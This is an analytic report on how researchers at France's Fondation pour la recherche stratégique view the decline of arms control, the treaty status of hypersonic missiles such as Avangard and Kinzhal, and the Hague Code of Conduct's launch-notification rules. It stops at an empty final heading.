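# The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on arms control for emerging and disruptive technologies

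## The foundation and its view of why arms control declined

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) is a French research centre for defence and international security. Its researchers have long written on arms control, meaning agreed limits or rules on weapons between states that remain rivals. Part of that work concerns emerging and disruptive technologies, such as artificial intelligence, cyber tools, hypersonic missiles and space systems, which may change how states fight or deter wars. FRS researchers write in their own names and do not always agree with one another.

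Sources differ on when the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) was founded. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *fondation pour la recherche strategique*, gives 1992 and dates its status as a "public utility foundation" to a decree of February 1993, while the nonproliferation.eu profile, *Foundation for Strategic Research*, gives 1998. The International Astronautical Federation's member page, *Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique*, lists 71 researchers, 26 of them permanent. FRS describes itself as independent, but the French state supplies much of its money. The subsidies in its 2024 accounts total about €1.84 million. Two thirds of that (€1,225,000) came from the Ministry of the Armed Forces, with €233,100 from the Prime Minister's services, €150,000 from Taiwan's representative office and €70,000 from the foreign ministry. FRS also earns income from studies for ministries, European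 institutions and companies. This funding is relevant to what FRS researchers say about French policy, although one of them called the Franco-British line on China inadequate while sitting beside a foreign ministry official.

Benjamin Hautecouverture works on non-proliferation and disarmament at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS). Emmanuelle Maitre, who has been at FRS since 2014, covers nuclear deterrence, disarmament and the spread of ballistic missiles. Stéphane Delory writes on missile technology. These three account for most of the foundation's work on the subject.

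### Terms, and the treaties that lapsed

French authors translate arms control as *maîtrise des armements*, "mastery" of armaments, and often keep the English term. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, is an example of arms control. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers (Maitre, *Expiration du traité New Start*, 2026).

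Several practices related to arms control have other aims. Non-proliferation is the effort to keep more states from acquiring a weapon, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 does for nuclear arms. Under export control, states license sales of sensitive goods, often using lists agreed among supplier states. The Missile Technology Control Regime coordinates these controls for missiles and their parts. A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that lowers the risk of misreading another state. An early example was the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement. Under New START, the parties inspected each other's sites until the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020, and inspections never resumed.

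Four agreements lapsed or lost their main parties between 2002 and 2026.

| Agreement | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Restricted American and Soviet missile defences | The United States announced its exit in December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and cited Russian violations |
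| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Let members observe each other's military activities from the air | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; it remains in force for the others |
| New START, 2010 | Capped deployed strategic nuclear weapons | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

### Hautecouverture's five causes

A treaty on hypersonic missiles or military AI would first need states that want one, and only then technical solutions. Hautecouverture was pessimistic about states' willingness when he spoke to the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly on 18 February 2026. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that arms control, in the form that Washington devised early in the Cold War to support deterrence, was a dead discipline.

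He saw New START's expiry thirteen days earlier as a symptom. Negotiators had put the treaty together in a hurry, as a first step towards a strategic dialogue and a much more ambitious successor, but neither followed. He considered that failure after 2011, and Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2023, more important than the expiry date. He compared each lapsed treaty to foam on a wave that formed in the 1990s. He also distrusts phrases such as "new nuclear age", because strategic change is slow: a technology under development may never be produced, or may be produced but never deployed.

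He attributed the decline to several causes. Political, military and strategic elites lost interest in arms control, not only neoconservatives such as John Bolton, who opposed it within the George W. Bush administration. Arms control had rested on parity with Russia and mutual vulnerability, and after the Cold War Americans no longer saw why parity mattered. Distrust between Washington and Moscow deepened. Europe ceased to be the main stake in their rivalry, and Europeans were slow to understand this. China's rise upset a balance that the United States and Russia had built for themselves. The two countries also wanted freedom to act against opponents they considered unpredictable.

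Most of this list goes back to a half-day conference that FRS held in Paris on 14 May 2019, when the INF Treaty was about to end. In the proceedings, edited by Hautecouverture (2019), the FRS researcher Philippe Gros described the American wish for freedom of action. Bruno Racine, then the foundation's president, pointed to Europe's loss of its central place and to a distrust that had weakened the treaties from within. Hautecouverture's own paper was milder than his later testimony. He thought the return of nuclear weapons to the centre of world politics had made arms control somewhat relevant again, though it could probably no longer structure the strategic order. He wrote that arms control had depended on a bipolar world, a conflict between the two poles that shaped everything else, and acceptance of parity by both.

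The claim that the decline came before rearmament fits the ABM Treaty well, since nobody was talking about a general build-up in 2002. It fits the INF Treaty less well. Hautecouverture himself told the deputies that the United States withdrew because some 80% of Chinese missile systems fall in the medium and intermediate ranges, which the treaty denied to the United States, and that Russian cheating was the stated reason. If so, China's arming helped to end a treaty between the United States and Russia. Gros gave a more mixed account in 2019, in which most experts accepted that Russia had broken the treaty, Bolton pushed for withdrawal, and the Pentagon wanted land-based missiles for use against Chinese forces. The cause matters for any remedy, because better relations with Moscow could ease the distrust but would not have removed the Chinese missiles.

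### A new demand, and an opening to China

Hautecouverture nonetheless thinks rearmament could bring governments back to the table. He cites Oreshnik, a missile Russia has fired at Ukraine twice. It is dual-capable, so a target state cannot tell from its flight whether the warhead is nuclear, and Russia has given no clear doctrine for its use. As such ambiguous weapons multiply, states might look for new ways to limit what he called the volume of violence. The phrase comes from the philosopher Raymond Aron, whose broad definition of arms control Hautecouverture had used in 2019. It covers any mechanism or behaviour, binding or not, that limits the scale of violence rather than the resort to it. Hautecouverture is therefore pronouncing the bilateral, parity-based treaty dead, and a revival of arms control could look quite different.

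Hautecouverture argued that future arms control would have to include China. He credited Donald Trump with seeing this in his first term, but found his method clumsy. Britain and France have in effect said that they will join a strategic dialogue once China's capabilities match those of Russia and the United States. Hautecouverture told the deputies that this position is no longer enough. He wants the two countries to open their own dialogue with China, possibly within the NPT, and to invite Chinese, Russians and Americans to a large conference in Europe, because he thinks the Americans are badly placed to draw China in. He admitted that many would call the idea unrealistic, and warned that a single meeting would not be enough because a real strategic dialogue takes years and personal relationships.

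Catherine Calothy, deputy director for strategic affairs, security and disarmament at the foreign ministry, was more cautious. Washington had proposed multilateral negotiations, but she doubted that China had any interest in joining them. She valued arms control only as a way to serve French security. She therefore argued that France should keep the existing forums working for when it needs them and build up its own means, such as long-range missiles, to negotiate from strength. She also said that international control of chemical weapons still functions, though slowly, in Syria and over Russian use in Ukraine. This partly answers the claim that arms control is a "dead discipline". On newer weapons, she said that no instrument covers drone fleets, and she treated the control of offensive cyber operations as an open question.

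She had modest hopes for the NPT review conference, due in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. She saw its task as preserving the treaty, probably without an agreed final document. Hautecouverture thought the NPT was healthier than its reputation suggested. Russia alone had blocked a text at the previous conference that the other parties were ready to accept, and he considered disarmament the only weak pillar of the treaty's three.

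The third witness, the jurist Serge Sur, agreed that arms control does not currently exist. He traced the damage to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield and above all to the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002, because a country that can protect its whole territory may be tempted to strike first. Hautecouverture partly accepted that date but would place the start of the decline some years earlier. Sur also blamed states without nuclear weapons, which came to reject a system that legitimised the arsenals of five powers. He proposed starting with modest confidence-building measures, first transparency about intentions and activities, then constraints such as limits on military manoeuvres. Negotiation could follow only once the climate had improved.

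Sur's comparison of China with France was perhaps the most useful remark about China that morning. France opposed arms control while it built its weapons, and joined the NPT only in 1992, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. If China is following the same course, its refusal may not be permanent, but a Franco-British invitation would come too early.

The proposal has since run into another difficulty. At the hearing Hautecouverture said that France, Britain and the United States were transparent and that China was not transparent at all. On 2 March 2026, however, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and stop publishing the number of its warheads. Maitre told the defence committee on 1 April that the change responded to the possibility of adversaries combining and to better defences, and noted that Britain had stopped disclosing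 its numbers in 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). The French decision leaves Paris and London with less standing to ask Beijing for figures.

### Maitre's case for restraint

Two weeks after that appearance, Maitre asked in the journal *Le Rubicon* whether the end of New START meant the death of arms control. Her answer was more hopeful than Hautecouverture's. She started from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, American theorists of the early Cold War, who reasoned that nuclear war would be collective suicide and that rivals therefore share an interest in removing the incentive to strike first, however bad their relations are.

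Maitre acknowledges that all three large nuclear powers currently resist limits. American strategists fear that New START's ceilings would be too low against Russia and China together. Russia does not want to accept parity with the United States while China builds without limits, and China believes a binding agreement would formalise American superiority. Each also seems confident that it could keep up in an arms race. Maitre's counterargument is mainly about cost. An American arsenal meant to outmatch two rivals combined would have to keep growing. Russia lacks the resources to keep pace, and China would have to take money from other defence programmes or from social spending. Missile defence worsens the problem because a shield such as Trump's planned "Golden Dome" gives adversaries a reason to build more offensive weapons.

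This shows what states would gain from restraint, but it is less clear when they will recognise those gains, and some of Maitre's own facts suggest a long wait. Washington and Moscow could return stored warheads to service within months, but larger increases need new industrial capacity, and existing modernisation programmes already fill the factories, so the heavy costs would come late. She adds that new weapons can serve as bargaining chips, as when NATO decided in 1979 to deploy missiles in Europe while offering talks on the Soviet SS-20, though the treaty that removed both came eight years later.

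Maitre is more specific than Hautecouverture about what new rules might cover, listing missile defences, anti-satellite weapons, the use of AI in strategic operations and nuclear-powered missiles. She concedes that small interceptors, ships and space sensors make it almost impossible to define what a missile defence treaty would forbid. More modest steps seem more likely, such as advance notice of missile tests and large exercises, crisis communication lines, and rules for incidents at sea. States have usually adopted these measures when relations were improving, but Maitre argues that they are more valuable when relations are bad.

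### After New START

Hautecouverture had expected Russia and the United States to keep to the old ceilings for about a year, and said observers should watch whether they would start a strategic dialogue in 2026. Early signs were faintly encouraging. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

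Six months later, there had been little progress. Russia had offered to keep the limits, but the United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China. A source told the Russian daily Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

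On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, their first three-way meeting, according to the Associated Press' *China and Russia say they and U.S. agree on UN reforms* (2026). They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) traces the vow against nuclear war to Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Emmanuel Puig of the French defence ministry had told the 2019 conference that the chance of China joining a three-way treaty on INF-type missiles was practically nil, and nothing in Shenzhen contradicts that. The meeting does count against Hautecouverture's belief that Washington is badly placed to bring China into a conversation. But the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'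 from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the text set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

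## Testing existing rules on hypersonic missiles

No new treaty is under negotiation, so for now any restraint on new weapons has to come from existing rules. Hypersonic missiles are the case FRS researchers have worked out in most detail. In *Hypersonic missiles*, Maitre and Delory (2023) define the weapon, check it against export controls and treaties, and ask what inspectors could verify. The same steps would work for other technologies. They ask in the subtitle whether these missiles are an evolution or a revolution, and lean towards evolution.

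### What counts as a hypersonic missile

Maitre and Delory define a hypersonic missile as one that flies faster than Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 km/s), spends most of its trajectory in the atmosphere and can manoeuvre. The US Congressional Budget Office, quoted in *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law* (2026), uses much the same definition. Speed alone would not distinguish these missiles, because every ballistic missile with a range over 300 km also exceeds 1.5 km/s, though mostly above the atmosphere and on an arc that a defender can calculate. Manoeuvring slows a missile down, and Brockmann and Stefanovich's *HGVs and HCM challenges for the MTCR* (2022), the study on which the FRS authors rely most for export controls, notes that hypersonic missiles are typically slower than ballistic ones.

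The definition covers two main types. A hypersonic glider is launched on a rocket, re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 to 120 km and then glides without an engine, sometimes bouncing off the denser layers of air. Its range depends on the rocket. Russia mounts its Avangard glider on the SS-19, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could give it a starting speed above 7 km/s and a range of more than 10,000 km. China's DF-17 uses a smaller rocket and belongs to a class with a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km.

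A hypersonic cruise missile is powered in flight, usually by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic airflow. A booster must first bring it up to speed. It then flies at Mach 5 to Mach 8, at an altitude of about 20 to 35 km, for a few minutes at most, because the combustion chamber cannot withstand the heat for longer. Maitre and Delory consider gliders the easier technology, since they build on decades of work on manoeuvring warheads.

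Some missiles are hard to classify. Kinzhal, which Russia launches from MiG-31 aircraft, has an ordinary rocket motor but manoeuvres within the atmosphere. Maitre and Delory first write that such hybrids meet the criteria, and later that Kinzhal is not strictly speaking a hypersonic missile. *Hypersonic Missile Proliferation* (Wright, 2022), a paper for an EU consortium of think tanks that FRS helps to run, leaves it out. With the Russian navy's Tsirkon, the uncertainty is about the engine. Maitre and Delory think it probably has a scramjet, but Wright could find no air inlets in footage of a 2022 launch and doubted that it was a true cruise missile. These doubts have limited legal importance because the main rules depend on range, payload, launch platform and flight path.

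### What export controls already cover

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 members, and NTI's list of them includes Russia but not China. The regime's annex divides goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages and re-entry vehicles. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of these items. Category II covers less sensitive items, which members license case by case.

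Maitre and Delory find the annex largely sufficient. It already lists boosters and propellants, scramjet and combined-cycle engines, guidance systems, heat shields, heat-resistant ceramics and hypersonic wind tunnels. A "catch-all" clause lets governments stop unlisted parts if they are meant for a system designed to carry weapons of mass destruction.

The annex does not name the glider itself, and its classification is unsettled. Brockmann and Stefanovich explain that the classification determines how much of the glider's weight counts as payload. If a glider is a ballistic missile's re-entry vehicle, all of its weight counts. If it is an unmanned aircraft, like a cruise missile, only the munition and a few other parts count. A hypothetical 700 kg glider with a 300 kg warhead would fall into Category I under the first reading and Category II under the second.

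There are reasonable arguments for and against treating hypersonic gliders as re-entry vehicles. Gliders stay up by aerodynamic lift, and traditional re-entry vehicles have almost none. But MTCR members long ago agreed to treat manoeuvring warheads as re-entry vehicles, and an unofficial American handbook to the annex mentions gliders as a possible type. *Hypersonic Weapons* (2019), by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, adds that a glider that destroys its target by impact alone would be part of the delivery vehicle rather than payload, so it might escape Category I.

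Maitre and Delory report proposals to write gliders into the annex, either as complete systems or as re-entry vehicles. They expect this to strengthen the regime without changing members' practice much. That seems right, but it also shows how little redrafting can achieve. China builds the DF-17 outside the regime, and Maitre and Delory note a striking similarity between its glider and North Korea's, which raises the question of Chinese help. Better wording in the annex would not prevent such help. Members' own policies can also loosen the rules. In a January 2025 memorandum, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, the US president told agencies to be more flexible in reviewing some Category I military exports.

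The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that controls exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, lists many of the same components. But it has no presumption of denial, and Maitre and Delory found that it had not updated its lists for hypersonic missiles. Neither regime limits the missiles a state builds for itself.

### What the treaties counted

Maitre and Delory write that under New START, an SS-19 carrying Avangard counted as one deployed ICBM and the glider counted as one of Russia's 1,550 permitted warheads. They rely on statements by Russian officials for this.

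UNODA and UNIDIR had reached the opposite conclusion about gliders four years earlier. The treaty defined a ballistic missile as one with a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path, which a glider does not have. The United States formally held that boost-glide weapons therefore fell outside the treaty, and the US Senate adopted an understanding to that effect when it approved ratification in 2010. Russia also argued that weapons without a ballistic trajectory should not count, but seemed open to discussing the question.

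The dates explain much of the contradiction. The UN study appeared in February 2019. In November, Russia's foreign ministry spoke of bringing Avangard under the treaty, and the first regiment entered service in December. Avangard seems to have been included more because Russia agreed to it, and perhaps because the system uses an existing ICBM, than because of the treaty's wording. The treaty probably would not have covered an American conventional glider.

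New START covered aircraft-launched missiles only through the long-range bombers that carried them, so it did not cover nuclear missiles on shorter-range planes. Since the INF Treaty ended, nothing has restricted American and Russian ground-launched hypersonic missiles of intermediate range.

Maitre and Delory suggest that a successor to New START could count every deployed strategic missile, or allow air-launched ones only on bombers that the treaty already counts. The American gliders are harder to include because they are conventional. Limiting them would turn a treaty on nuclear forces into one on strategic weapons in general, and Maitre and Delory foresee major political obstacles to that.

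### Four missiles against the rules

The table applies these rules to four missiles. "Authors" marks what Maitre and Delory write about the missile or its whole class. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from the rules and the missile's reported characteristics.

| Missile | MTCR | INF Treaty, until 2019 | New START, until 5 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard: Russian glider in silos, nuclear | Controlled as a re-entry vehicle (authors); Category I on either reading, with a reported warhead of 2,000–4,000 kg (inferred) | Outside: range above 5,500 km (inferred) | Booster counted as one deployed ICBM, glider as one of 1,550 warheads (authors) | No binding limit (inferred) |
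| DF-17: Chinese glider on road-mobile launchers, possibly dual-capable | Controlled as a re-entry vehicle (authors), but China is not a member (inferred) | Range and land basing fit the ban, but China was not a party (inferred) | Outside: bilateral treaty without China (authors) | No change (inferred) |
| Tsirkon: Russian ship-launched missile, possibly dual-capable | Scramjets are listed (authors); category of the whole missile unclear (inferred) | Outside at sea; the ban would have caught a land-based version (inferred) | Outside: not a ballistic missile or a bomber weapon (inferred) | No change (inferred) |
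| Kinzhal: Russian air-launched missile, dual-capable | Rocket propulsion and guidance are listed (authors); whole missile near the threshold, with a reported warhead of about 480 kg (inferred) | Outside: air-launched (inferred) | Outside: the MiG-31 is not a long-range bomber (inferred) | No change (inferred) |

Only Avangard lost a legal limit when New START expired. A political promise has replaced that limit. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February 2026 that Moscow would respect the old ceilings as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records that Russia's original offer was for one year and did not include verification.

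Kinzhal's position in the table points to a weakness in the 500 kg threshold. Governments chose that figure to match the likely weight of a new nuclear power's first warhead, but a precise conventional missile can do serious damage with a lighter one. Tsirkon might also fall below the threshold, since Maitre and Delory describe its payload as very limited. However, Brockmann and Stefanovich expect most hypersonic cruise missiles to exceed it.

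### Three proposals the authors reject

The UN study raised the possibility of a treaty banning hypersonic weapons. Maitre and Delory answer that no state has proposed one. This political objection does not settle whether a narrower ban would be worthwhile. In 2022, Wright suggested that EU members renounce long-range conventional hypersonic missiles and campaign for a global ban before anyone fielded them, because states rarely give up weapons already in service. Maitre and Delory note that Washington has not given up its ambition to strike anywhere in the world with conventional weapons, which makes its consent unlikely, even though it might seem to give up little because its programmes had shifted by 2022 to ranges of about 2,000 to 3,000 km.

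A ban on flight tests would be more modest. Its supporters compare it to the nuclear test-ban treaty, since it would slow both the spread of gliders and their improvement. Maitre and Delory again consider it unrealistic, this time because a glider on a booster is hard to distinguish from a ballistic missile with a manoeuvring warhead. UNODA and UNIDIR added that states close to deployment might rush to test before a ban took effect.

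The third proposal, from a 2017 RAND Corporation study, was for the United States, Russia and China to keep the technology from all other countries. India objected to such an unequal arrangement, and Maitre and Delory doubt that the three powers would deny the technology to their own allies. Events support their doubt, since the United States was already developing a hypersonic cruise missile with Australia, and in April 2022 the two countries and Britain announced joint work on hypersonics.

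### What inspectors could check

In 2019 Rose Gottemoeller, then NATO's deputy secretary general, suggested that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles could cover nuclear ones alone. Such an agreement would leave out most hypersonic weapons. Inspectors would also have to establish whether a missile carried a nuclear or conventional warhead, which they could not tell from the outside of a dual-capable weapon such as Kinzhal. Brockmann and Stefanovich propose that states at least explain their procedures for switching a missile from a conventional to a nuclear payload. These explanations would help in peacetime, but a target state could not rely on them once a missile was in the air.

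Covering all warheads avoids that difficulty but creates another. Maitre and Delory think a moratorium on land-based launchers would be most feasible, because limits on ships and aircraft would require intrusive inspections that rivals are unlikely to accept now. Such a moratorium could cover the DF-17 if China joined, but not Kinzhal or the naval Tsirkon. Even the agreed procedures for land-based missiles had little chance to work on Avangard, because New START inspections stopped about three months after its first regiment entered service.

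Distinguishing gliders from manoeuvring warheads is the most difficult problem, because both are launched by ballistic boosters and can change course on the way down. They differ in how long they glide. Maitre and Delory found no public information on how long Avangard glides, and they allow that it may behave like an "extended" manoeuvring re-entry vehicle. Outside experts similarly disagreed over whether the vehicle in a January 2022 North Korean test was a glider or a manoeuvring warhead.

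If gliders are a kind of manoeuvring warhead, the MTCR already covers them in its strictest category. But the same likeness would let a state evade a ban on glider tests by describing its test as something else. A new agreement would therefore need its own definition of a glider, perhaps based on the share of the flight spent gliding, and a way to measure that share. Maitre and Delory consider declarations by states second-best but more realistic for now.

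### Evolution or revolution

Hypersonic speed is not new. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Hypersonic Weapons Fact Sheet* (2023) identifies guided manoeuvre within the atmosphere as the new element, but the Soviet Union began work on the Albatross glider, a forerunner of Avangard, in the 1980s. Competition from simpler weapons partly explains why development took so long. A historian quoted in European Security & Defence's *Mach beyond the technical edge of hypersonic missiles* (2025) describes officers who saw some merit in hypersonics but needed conventional bombers and missiles sooner.

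Maitre and Delory conclude that hypersonic missiles will probably not alter the strategic balance in the foreseeable future or replace existing systems in large numbers. The figures for Avangard support this. Russia had delivered six by 2022, against a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, and UNODA and UNIDIR expected no more than about a dozen gliders on each side. Russia's ordinary ICBMs can already get through American defences, so Avangard is mainly insurance against better defences in future.

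The case for a revolution rests more on what might happen in a crisis. FlightGlobal reported that the missiles could defeat all current defences and leave only seconds of warning. The claim about warning time is too strong for gliders, because early-warning satellites would probably detect the booster's launch, as UNODA and UNIDIR pointed out. The satellites might then lose track of the glider for most of its flight, leaving a government unsure which country was the target, or whether the missile was heading for its nuclear forces. The Deep Cuts Commission also thought alarmism misplaced, but warned of new paths to unintended escalation in *Inadvertent escalation risks of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Vehicles*.

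Wright takes a similar view. He calls the weapons an "evolutionary advancement" on cruise missiles, but fears that a state expecting a sudden attack on its leaders or nuclear forces might strike first. He makes an exception for a conventional glider accurate enough to hit targets at intercontinental range, which would be a new kind of threat because it would allow strategic attacks without nuclear weapons. Maitre and Delory describe the same fear among Russian strategists, who worry that American conventional strikes could destroy much of Russia's arsenal and that missile defences could stop the rest. The "evolution" judgement is therefore safest for the missiles that existed in 2023, and would need revisiting if such a glider entered service with the satellites needed to guide it.

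Combat since then has given the sceptics some support. Maitre and Delory noted that Kinzhal's use in Ukraine had not yet tested it against heavily defended areas. In May 2023 a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot one down over Kyiv, as the Pentagon confirmed. Defences can evidently stop such a missile, though one interception does not show how often. Because Kinzhal is the hybrid that Wright excludes, the result is weak evidence about Avangard or the DF-17. Deployment has also been slower than governments promised. The US Army, for example, missed its 2023 date for fielding the Dark Eagle glider.

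Oreshnik, the dual-capable missile that Hautecouverture cited, also complicates the argument because it is an intermediate-range ballistic missile, not a glider. The danger of misreading a warhead comes from dual-capable design, so a rule written only for hypersonic missiles would leave much of that danger in place. Brockmann and Stefanovich therefore want arms control to address long-range precision weapons as a group, starting with an arrangement for hypersonic ones.

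## Launch notifications and the foundation's work for the European Union

While limits verified by inspection are out of reach, Maitre and Delory favour confidence-building measures, mainly announcing test launches in advance. Most of the foundation's work on this idea concerns the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which FRS also promotes with European Union funding.

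### What the Hague Code asks of states

Ninety-three states adopted the Code on 25 November 2002. According to *The Hague Code of Conduct*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, it was partly a reaction to a 1999 Russian proposal for a missile regime as broad as the NPT. The Code is far more modest, with voluntary membership and political rather than legal commitments.

FRS's *Key documents about the HCoC* reproduces the code's text. Subscribers promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also agree not to help the missile programmes of countries that may be acquiring such weapons in breach of their obligations.

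Each year a subscriber outlines its ballistic missile policy and gives the number and generic class of the missiles it launched in the previous year. It may add details of its missile systems and test sites, which the Code mentions only as examples of openness. Before a launch, it notifies the other subscribers of the missile's generic class, the launch area, and the planned time window and direction. Subscribers post these documents on an online platform that Austria manages.

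Space launchers are subject to the same reporting duties, because they share much of their technology with long-range missiles and a space programme can conceal a military one. Governments should also consider inviting foreign observers to their launch sites, though each host government decides how much the observers see.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that the Code has no mechanism for verifying these declarations. According to FRS's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), the Code also sets no clear deadline for notifications and does not firmly define the missiles and launchers concerned. Subscribers could tighten these rules only by consensus, which gives Russia, among others, a veto.

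The Code had 145 subscribers in August 2026, the same number as in March 2024, when Qatar joined. India joined in 2016. China is the most important state that has not joined, and the others include Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea. FRS's *Issue Briefs* report that Bolivia, Brazil, Cuba and Mexico object to the Code's limited scope and to its adoption outside the United Nations. Some governments support the Code without joining it. The UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution in its favour passed by 167 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions.

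### A Chinese test launch

In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched ballistic missile over the Pacific. It landed about 300 km east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by FRS. China had warned several countries and temporarily restricted shipping and air traffic around the test area. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed they had received notice but expressed concern. The US State Department complained that the warning came only a few hours ahead and gave too few details.

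If China had belonged to the Code, it should have notified all the other subscribers, not just the governments it chose to tell. They would have learned that a submarine-launched missile was due to leave a given area, in a given direction, within a given period. That should be enough to stop a radar operator from mistaking the test for an attack. The Code would not have required China to disclose the model, the number or type of warheads, the point of impact, or whether the payload could manoeuvre. Membership would not have settled the American complaint about timing either, because the Code does not forbid giving only a few hours' notice.

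On 11 August the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space launchers. They did so at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. All of them subscribe to the Code, which requires less than they were asking for. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political". He said that China's past notifications were voluntary, that neither this practice nor the Code bound it, and that the United States' own record on notifications was open to criticism.

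A notification of a Russian Avangard test could be even less informative. Maitre and Delory conclude that Russia, as a subscriber to the Code, must announce such tests because a ballistic missile launches the glider, and they think it has very probably done so. But Russia could give the generic class simply as an intercontinental missile, and the planned direction reveals less about the glider's path because it can turn after release.

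### The missiles it misses

The Code covers only ballistic missiles and space launchers, not hypersonic cruise missiles, so it does not require Russia to announce tests of Tsirkon. Gliders launched on ballistic boosters are arguably covered, but the Code's focus on weapons of mass destruction leaves room for exceptions. The US Army's Dark Eagle glider is conventional, so the United States could reasonably argue that it need not report the tests.

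FRS authors had already examined this problem in the foundation's research papers on the Code. *Ballistic missiles and conventional strike weapons* (2020) calls the line between conventional missiles and carriers of weapons of mass destruction fictitious, since any ballistic missile can carry either type of payload. The paper also notes that the Code, unlike the MTCR, sets no threshold for range or payload, so nearly every ballistic missile would fall under it. Maitre and Delory write that in practice states generally use technical criteria based on the MTCR, which are poorly suited to long-range precision weapons. They suggest that subscribers consider applying the same transparency to conventional strategic weapons.

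Wars have since made that harder. Armies now fire ballistic missiles regularly, and some guided rockets built for conventional strikes have enough range to count as ballistic systems. FRS's *HCoC and uses of ballistic missiles* (2024) argues that the Code logically does not require states to announce strikes, because notification exists to prevent others from confusing tests with strikes. This is an interpretation, since the Code refers to "launches and test flights", but no army would warn its enemy of an attack. Governments that regard the guided rockets as ordinary artillery may also see little reason to report their tests.

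Ordinary cruise missiles raise a similar difficulty. Delory, Maitre and Masson (2019), in *Opening HCoC to cruise missiles*, saw a clear interest in adding them, because they can be very effective carriers of weapons of mass destruction and some states cite their exclusion as a reason for not joining. But many armed forces use cruise missiles as conventional weapons, and the paper considers it unthinkable that their governments would accept this kind of measure for missiles they fire in combat. An extension limited to nuclear-capable missiles would be easier to accept, but governments would then have to agree on how to treat dual-capable ones. A workshop described in VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026) still listed cruise missiles and drones among the weapons not covered.

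Maitre and Delory also propose measures outside the Code. States could announce all tests of gliders and cruise missiles, or widen the notification agreements that some of them already have.

| Arrangement | Parties | Launches covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Code, 2002 | 145 states | Ballistic missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction; space launchers |
| 1988 agreement | United States and Russia | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles |
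| Sino-Russian agreement | China and Russia | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles; space launchers |
| 2005 agreement | India and Pakistan | Land- and sea-based ballistic missiles |

Adding gliders and hypersonic cruise missiles to the Sino-Russian and Indo-Pakistani agreements would bring in China and Pakistan without asking them to join the Code, and would avoid the consensus rule. But a bilateral notice goes only to the partner, so Washington, Tokyo and Paris would receive no notices under an expanded agreement between Beijing and Moscow.

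### China, space and the later papers

The 2021 paper *The HCoC and China* attributes China's absence from the Code to its traditional secrecy about strategic missiles and its exports of ballistic systems and technology, according to the summary in FRS's *Research Papers*. The exports matter because the Code asks subscribers not to assist certain missile programmes. China's notification in July suggests that it is willing to announce some launches, so the Code's wider commitments may be the greater obstacle.

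Another paper, *The Hague Code of Conduct and Space* (2022), examines whether the Code can remain relevant as the space industry changes. *The Rise of Small Launchers* (April 2024) addresses one part of that question. Small launcher programmes have multiplied and more countries have the industrial capacity to build such rockets, reviving the worry that some could be turned into missiles. The Code needs no extension in this area because it has covered space launchers from the start.

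A later paper, *The Growing Appeal of Missiles*, examines why states buy and develop missiles. Another, *The Shield and the Sword*, deals with missile defence, which has become more attractive since the fighting between Israel and Iran. It finds that arms control and confidence-building can only partly ease the competition between missiles and defences.

### Whether unverified declarations are worth anything

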